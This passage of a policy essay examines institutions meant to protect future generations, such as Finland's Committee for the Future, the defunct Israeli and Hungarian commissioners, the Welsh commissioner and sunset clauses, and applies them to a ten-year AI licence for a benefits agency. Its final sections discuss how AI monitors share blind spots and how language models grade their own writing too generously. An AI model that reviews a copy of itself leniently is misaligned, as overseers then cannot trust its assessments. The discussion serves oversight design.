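John and MacAskill also propose a futures assembly, a permanent body of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary. Because they would not need donors or votes, they would have less reason to favour quick results. No government had tried this when John and MacAskill made the proposal, but Ireland's citizens' assembly, set up in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. That is good evidence that ordinary citizens can deal with a question politicians have avoided, but weaker evidence that they would speak up for people not yet born, since the Irish members were discussing laws they would live under.

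A posterity impact statement would extend the environmental assessments that many countries already require. Anyone proposing a law with significant effects beyond the next two to four years would have to publish those effects and a plan to limit the harm. Harm in 200 years would count as much as harm today, unless nobody could tell whether the law made it more likely. The penalty for a bad statement might be only embarrassment, or legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. For AI, such a rule could require a ministry to estimate, before signing a contract, what it would cost to leave the supplier ten years later.

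Someone would have to judge whether the statements were honest. A commenter on *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform* would give this job to a single agency instead of the courts, because a government can dismiss an agency head who makes unreasonable rulings. But that government would often have written the statements, and it could also dismiss an agency head for rulings it found inconvenient.

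The most radical proposal, from John and MacAskill, is an upper house of the legislature devoted to future generations. Every law would have to pass both houses. Members would be chosen by lottery, with some places reserved for experts, and their pensions would depend on a judgement, made decades later, of how well things had turned out. A later upper house might make that judgement, knowing that its successors would judge it in turn. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and think it would need a much more future-minded culture than any country has now.

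### Who can speak for future people?

Future people cannot choose their representatives, correct them or vote them out. One commissioner might think future people need AI-designed medicines as soon as possible, while another might think they need a long pause in AI development, and nobody could ask them who was right. A member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, complained that the country's commissioner for future generations had failed to separate providing facts from deciding what was morally good.

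Guardians of young children face a milder form of this problem, and most countries let them act anyway. Some interests are also easy to predict. Later generations will probably want clean water and the ability to change their government, whatever else they value. A body that only kept choices open would have a stronger claim to speak for them than one that chose on their behalf, though it could still leave people poorer by refusing a useful AI system.

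The legitimacy of an unelected chamber is harder to defend. If it blocked a law that voters wanted, they might conclude that the state no longer cared about them, and a government that loses its citizens' trust becomes worse at planning. John and MacAskill point out that women's suffrage must once have seemed just as radical. The comparison is imperfect because women could use the vote themselves, whereas a chamber for future people would give more votes to some people alive today.

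A public body created during a brief period of political concern about the future might still be working after that concern fades, as long as abolishing it takes more effort than ignoring it. Another objection is that these institutions are redundant if politicians care about the future and bound to fail otherwise, but this assumes that political will stays constant.

### What happened to four real bodies

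| Body | Dates | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee for the Future, Finland | Since 1993, permanent since 2000 | Drafts parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Still active |
| Commission for Future Generations, Israel | 2001–2006 | Could delay a bill while it prepared an opinion | Abolished after one term |
| Commissioner for Future Generations, Hungary | 2008–2012 | Investigated complaints and called on authorities to halt environmental damage | Merged into a general ombudsman's office |
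| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | Since 2016 | Reviews public bodies, which must respond to its recommendations | Still active, funded by ministers |

Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament and does not usually handle bills. Its clearest effect is on procedure. The committee's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021) describes how the government must send parliament a report on the country's long-term choices once every electoral period. The committee then drafts a reply. Ministers therefore have to put their view of the future in writing, but they don't have to act on it.

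The Finnish committee has also done the most work on AI. Its report *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022) includes the transcript of a written discussion, held during a meeting, between members and two characters created with GPT-3, an early language model. Its 272-page study *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (2025) was produced with AI assistance and documents its methods in detail so that others can assess their reliability. The committee's latest AI-assisted study, *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), sorts 100 expected technologies into 12 groups and examines their possible effects on society.

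The committee has probably lasted because it cannot block laws and its members belong to the parties that would have to vote to abolish it.

Israel's commission had much more access to lawmaking. Its guide, reposted long after the commission closed, reproduces the law that created it (Knesset Commission for Future Generations, 2016). Parliament had to send the commissioner every bill, and committees had to invite him to debates on bills he considered important to future generations. He could demand documents from ministries, local councils and state companies, although a minister could refuse for reasons of security, foreign relations or public safety. He also sat on the steering committee that drew up a mandatory pension law after the country's pension funds ran into deficit.

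Committee chairmen had to give the commissioner reasonable time to prepare an opinion, which in practice let him delay a bill. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), he seldom used this power, and only behind the scenes, because delays antagonised all sides. Members of the Knesset abolished the commission anyway, citing its cost and its authority to interfere in their work. Technology was part of its remit, but it closed long before AI became an important political subject.

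In Hungary, parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate citizens' complaints, demand documents and take part in court cases. In one of his office's best-known cases, he objected to a straw-burning power station planned near the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site. The station never opened, though local people were fighting it too. A new constitution reorganised the country's ombudsmen from January 2012. A deputy ombudsman still covers future generations, but depends on the chief ombudsman for most formal action. Fülöp's work was mainly environmental and did not deal with AI.

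John and MacAskill conclude from the Israeli and Hungarian cases that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are too partisan to survive an election cycle. This is plausible, but two cases are weak evidence, and neither body could veto a law. Israel's commission outlasted the 2003 election. In Hungary, a government with two-thirds of the seats was rewriting the whole constitution, so it might have weakened even a cautious commissioner.

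### The Welsh commissioner's second decade

The Well-being of Future Generations Act requires 55 Welsh public bodies to consider the long term in their decisions. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales advises them, monitors their progress, and can formally review how a body is applying the Act. The body must take part and respond to the recommendations, but need not follow them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, held two reviews. Her successor, Derek Walker, opened one on renewable energy in November 2026, which the commissioner's *Section 20 Review* (2026) lists as Project Ynni.

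The best account of the results is *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. It found good practice in places but little change across the system. Witnesses complained that the Act lacked enforcement power, and one institute warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's language while undermining its aims. The economist Calvin Jones pointed out that the commissioner has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

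Environmental groups told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. But Price reports in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that a seaweed farm, Câr-y-Môr, relied on it to win an appeal against a short-term licence. Both accounts could be right if the groups meant challenges in court. The appeal is one of the few specific effects of the Act that anyone has documented, and the farm was more responsible for it than the commissioner was. Several witnesses thought it almost impossible to prove that the Act had caused any particular policy.

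Howe and the Welsh auditor general both preferred persuasion to penalties, and two academics cited Israel as a warning against giving a commissioner too much power. The committee took a middle course, asking the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges and having parliament appoint the commissioner and fund the office. At present the First Minister makes the appointment and the government sets the budget. A change in accounting rules has stopped the office from saving money for its expensive formal reviews, which shows that a government could weaken an overseer unintentionally and without a vote.

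Labour passed the Act in 2015 and led the Welsh Government throughout the commissioner's first decade. The office's survival is therefore weak evidence of how a hostile government would treat it.

In the *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales writes that AI has become one of the office's main concerns. In 2025 the commissioner recommended a commission to examine AI's effects on public services, the workforce and digital infrastructure. The Welsh Government replied "Not applicable" in its *Annex 1* (2026), because ministers had already formed an AI advisory group and helped to write ethical guidelines. That group is a poor substitute for an independent inquiry, because the government that formed it is also deploying the technology.

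In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approvals of AI data centres until national guidance was in place. Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* reports that the government replied that it would publish planning principles before the end of the year. Walker's reasons mostly concerned energy, water and local communities, not who holds political power. He also wants the Welsh parliament to create its own Committee for the Future, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Think 100 Years Ahead Not 100 Days*. That would give Wales both a Finnish-style committee and a commissioner outside parliament.

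### Laws that expire

A scheduled review is weaker than a sunset clause because it only obliges legislators to look at a law again. If they do nothing, the law stays in force instead of expiring.

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years. He reasoned that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation has no right to bind the next. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, so the majority that had made a law would then no longer exist. He did not think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute, because factions, bribery and unfair representation could prevent a majority from using it.

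Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, who can fairly be asked to share the cost. He also thought that property would lose value as each deadline approached, and that people who don't repeal a law can be assumed to accept it. Because people live longer now, Jefferson's method would today give a period of well over 30 years, which is far too long for software that changes every few months.

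Fourteen American states have a milder version of the idea. They ask voters every 10, 16 or 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. Michigan asks every 16 years, and its voters said no in 1978, 1994, 2010 and 2026. The share voting no was 66.6% in 2010, according to The Arab American News' *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan’s November ballot* (2026), and 75.6% in an early count from November 2026, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). No state has called a convention through one of these automatic votes since the 1980s.

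Voters may simply like their constitutions. Opponents of a convention in Michigan argued that the state could amend its constitution one subject at a time, and that lobbyists might use a convention to undo amendments voters had already passed. The ballot offered only a general revision or nothing, so people who wanted one change had to risk others they didn't want.

The counting rules matter too. CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention* (2026) explains that many voters used to skip the question, and because a convention needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election, a blank answer in effect counted as a no. Michigan changed this rule in 1960, and the next year voters approved the convention that wrote the present constitution.

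### How often do governments renew expiring powers?

No reliable overall renewal rate exists for sunset clauses, and results vary greatly with the kind of power. Security powers are the most discouraging case. Britain passed a terrorism law with "Temporary Provisions" in its title in 1974, and its successors lasted until a permanent law replaced them more than 25 years later. When 16 surveillance provisions of the American Patriot Act were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because it failed to agree on another extension.

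Other powers have ended on time, including most of Britain's temporary powers under the Coronavirus Act, which expired in March 2022 once the emergency had eased. Texas gives most state agencies an expiry date and has a legislative commission to review them. In several hundred reviews since 1977, the state has abolished around 40 agencies and merged about 50 others. Most agencies survive, often with changes, as one would expect if most are useful.

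The Texan system probably works better because it has staff, a timetable and a written evaluation. *Parliamentary Oversight and Sunset Clauses* (Klein, 2024) proposes something similar for Israel, where regulations would expire automatically and a bipartisan parliamentary committee would oversee them.

Deadlines also give power to anyone who can block a renewal. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas held up a bill that would have kept the state's medical board and several other agencies operating, to force a special session on unrelated subjects. Protections can also expire, as the American ban on assault weapons did in 2004, although polls showed that most people supported it. An AI company that could not get a safety law repealed might wait for it to expire. Expiry dates therefore make more sense for permission to use AI than for the rules that restrain it.

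### A ten-year licence for AI in a public agency

Suppose a benefits agency employs 400 assessors to decide 400,000 claims a year. In January 2027 the legislature gives it a licence to use AI to decide claims. The licence expires after ten years unless legislators renew it.

If the agency stops hiring assessors and a tenth of them leave each year, about 140 will remain by 2037, and most of those will not have decided a claim for years. The legislature could still vote against renewal, but its members would know that claimants would then stop getting paid, so they would vote to renew.

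Refusal is a real option only if the agency keeps enough skilled people. It could keep 40 assessors to decide a random tenth of claims by hand. Their wages would come to a ninth of what it saves on the other 360. Suppose each assessor can train three recruits at a time and training takes six months. If only these 40 teach, the agency would be back to 400 assessors in 18 months. If it had kept only five, it would take more than 13 years. Letting recruits teach as soon as they qualify would cut that to two years, but the training would probably be worse.

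The 40 assessors would also provide a check on the AI. If they reject 30% of their claims and the AI rejects 31%, after a year the gap would be about four times the standard error, and so very unlikely to be chance. This comparison works only if the assessors can't see what the AI would have decided. It wouldn't show which of them was right, so someone would have to examine a sample of cases in detail.

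Second, the agency needs the case files in a format other systems can read, the written rules assessors used before 2027, and every version of the AI's instructions. It also needs figures from before the switch on error rates, waiting times and the cost of each decision. The original contract should secure the rights to all of these records.

The agency also needs a working alternative, which could be human assessors, a second supplier or both. A yearly week without AI, like the one suggested for the town's planning office, would test it. If the alternative fails, the legislature will find out years before the vote rather than weeks.

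The timetable has to leave enough time to replace the system before the licence expires. If returning to human assessors takes 18 months, legislators must vote by the middle of 2035, so an independent review should start in 2034. Legislators should be able to renew the licence, renew it for only some kinds of claim, change supplier or phase the system out. If they could only renew the whole licence or end it, they would be more likely to renew it, as may have happened in Michigan. The law could allow one emergency extension of up to a year, but if ministers could repeat it, they could keep postponing the expiry date.

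The supplier could replace the model many times in ten years, so the licence should also reopen early after any update that materially changes the agency's decisions. This condition would be similar to the trigger Caputo proposes.

The supplier will want to influence the vote and may have money to spend on it. On the same day they rejected the convention, Michigan's voters approved a measure that limits this kind of spending. As The Arab American News describes it, the measure bars political contributions from companies that hold or seek state or local contracts worth more than $250,000 a year, and from people and groups with substantial connections to them. An AI supplier covered by such a rule could not donate to the politicians who would decide on its renewal, but it could still hire lobbyists or advertise the benefits of automation.

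If the AI is faster, fairer and cheaper than the 40 assessors, the legislature would be right to approve renewal, and the agency will have the evidence to justify it.

### Who oversees the overseers?

A review scheduled for 2034 needs a body to run it. Ministers can defund or abolish a weak reviewer, while a strong one may become the kind of entrenched power it was meant to prevent. John and MacAskill's proposed upper house would be able to veto ordinary legislation, including any that weakened it. Iran's 1979 constitution created a Guardian Council of twelve clerics and lawyers to protect the republic's founding principles. The council can block laws and decide who may run for office, and it has used its power over candidates to keep reformers off the ballot.

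One way to reduce both dangers is to make some of an overseer's powers permanent and others temporary. Its right to see documents and publish findings could be permanent and hard to repeal, because publication doesn't force anyone to do anything. Any power to delay a law or suspend a system could expire every few years unless renewed. If a government refused to renew it, the overseer could still report on what the government did next.

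Fixed terms protect the person in the job. Israel's commissioner served five years, and parliament's Speaker could remove him only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, and only if a parliamentary committee agreed. But the Speaker could also reappoint him, so a commissioner who wanted another term had a reason to please the Speaker. The Welsh commissioner serves a single seven-year term and so has no such incentive. A fixed term does not protect the office, since a parliament can wait for the term to end and then abolish the office, as the Knesset did.

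Staggered terms slow a government's takeover of a board. If a board has nine members with nine-year terms and replaces one each year, a government that fills every vacancy has appointed four members after four years and a majority after five. This protects well against a single bad government but very little against one that has already become hard to remove, which is when the board would matter most.

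Dividing appointments between rivals looks more promising, but depends on details that few people read. In Israel, a panel of three members of parliament and three academics shortlisted candidates for commissioner, and each candidate needed the support of at least four of the six. But a parliamentary committee chose the academics, and the governing coalition would normally have a majority on that committee. In Iran, the supreme leader appointed half of the Guardian Council. Parliament elected the other half from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the supreme leader had also appointed.

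An Israeli bill from 2026 shows another weakness, which is how empty seats get filled. The bill would create a commission of inquiry into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, with the coalition and the opposition each choosing members. The Times of Israel's *Knesset panel revises bill creating political Oct. 7 probe, preserves coalition control* quotes a warning that the coalition might end up appointing everyone. If the opposition boycotts the process, the state comptroller would fill its seats, according to QOSHE's *Updated bill on Oct. 7 probe allows new comptroller to fill spots*, and the newly elected comptroller is the prime minister's personal lawyer. A rule for filling empty seats should therefore never reward the side that provoked the boycott. Leaving the seats empty is not much better, because a government could then paralyse the board by refusing to appoint anyone.

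Rival monitors can catch problems that a single one misses. If each monitor independently misses 40% of problems, two monitors will both miss 16%, and three will all miss about 6%. The overlap costs money and can confuse people. In Wales, the commissioner and the auditor general had to sign an agreement about who does what, and the auditor general said he would not have designed their duties that way.

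Adding monitors helps less if they all use the same AI. Suppose each monitor misses 40% of problems, with 30 of those percentage points due to a blind spot in the shared model and the rest independent. Three monitors together will then miss slightly more than 30% of problems, and adding ten more will hardly help. Models from different companies can share weaknesses too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

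An overseer that uses AI to review AI may also be too lenient. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models asked to grade texts tended to score their own writing higher than other texts that human judges considered equally good. Newer models may behave differently, but an overseer should test for this bias before it lets a model assess decisions made by a copy of itself. Finland's committee publishes the details of its AI-assisted methods, which helps outsiders find mistakes, but publishing them would not reveal options that the model never suggested.

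To be independent, the reviewers' tools therefore have to differ from the agency's in more than brand. In the benefits example, the reviewers could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers, so that the agency's supplier could not alter it or see their questions. They could plant faulty cases to see what the model misses. They could also give a few hundred randomly chosen claims to experienced assessors who used no AI. At two hours a claim, 500 claims would take one person about seven months, a small expense for a decision affecting four million claims over the following ten years.
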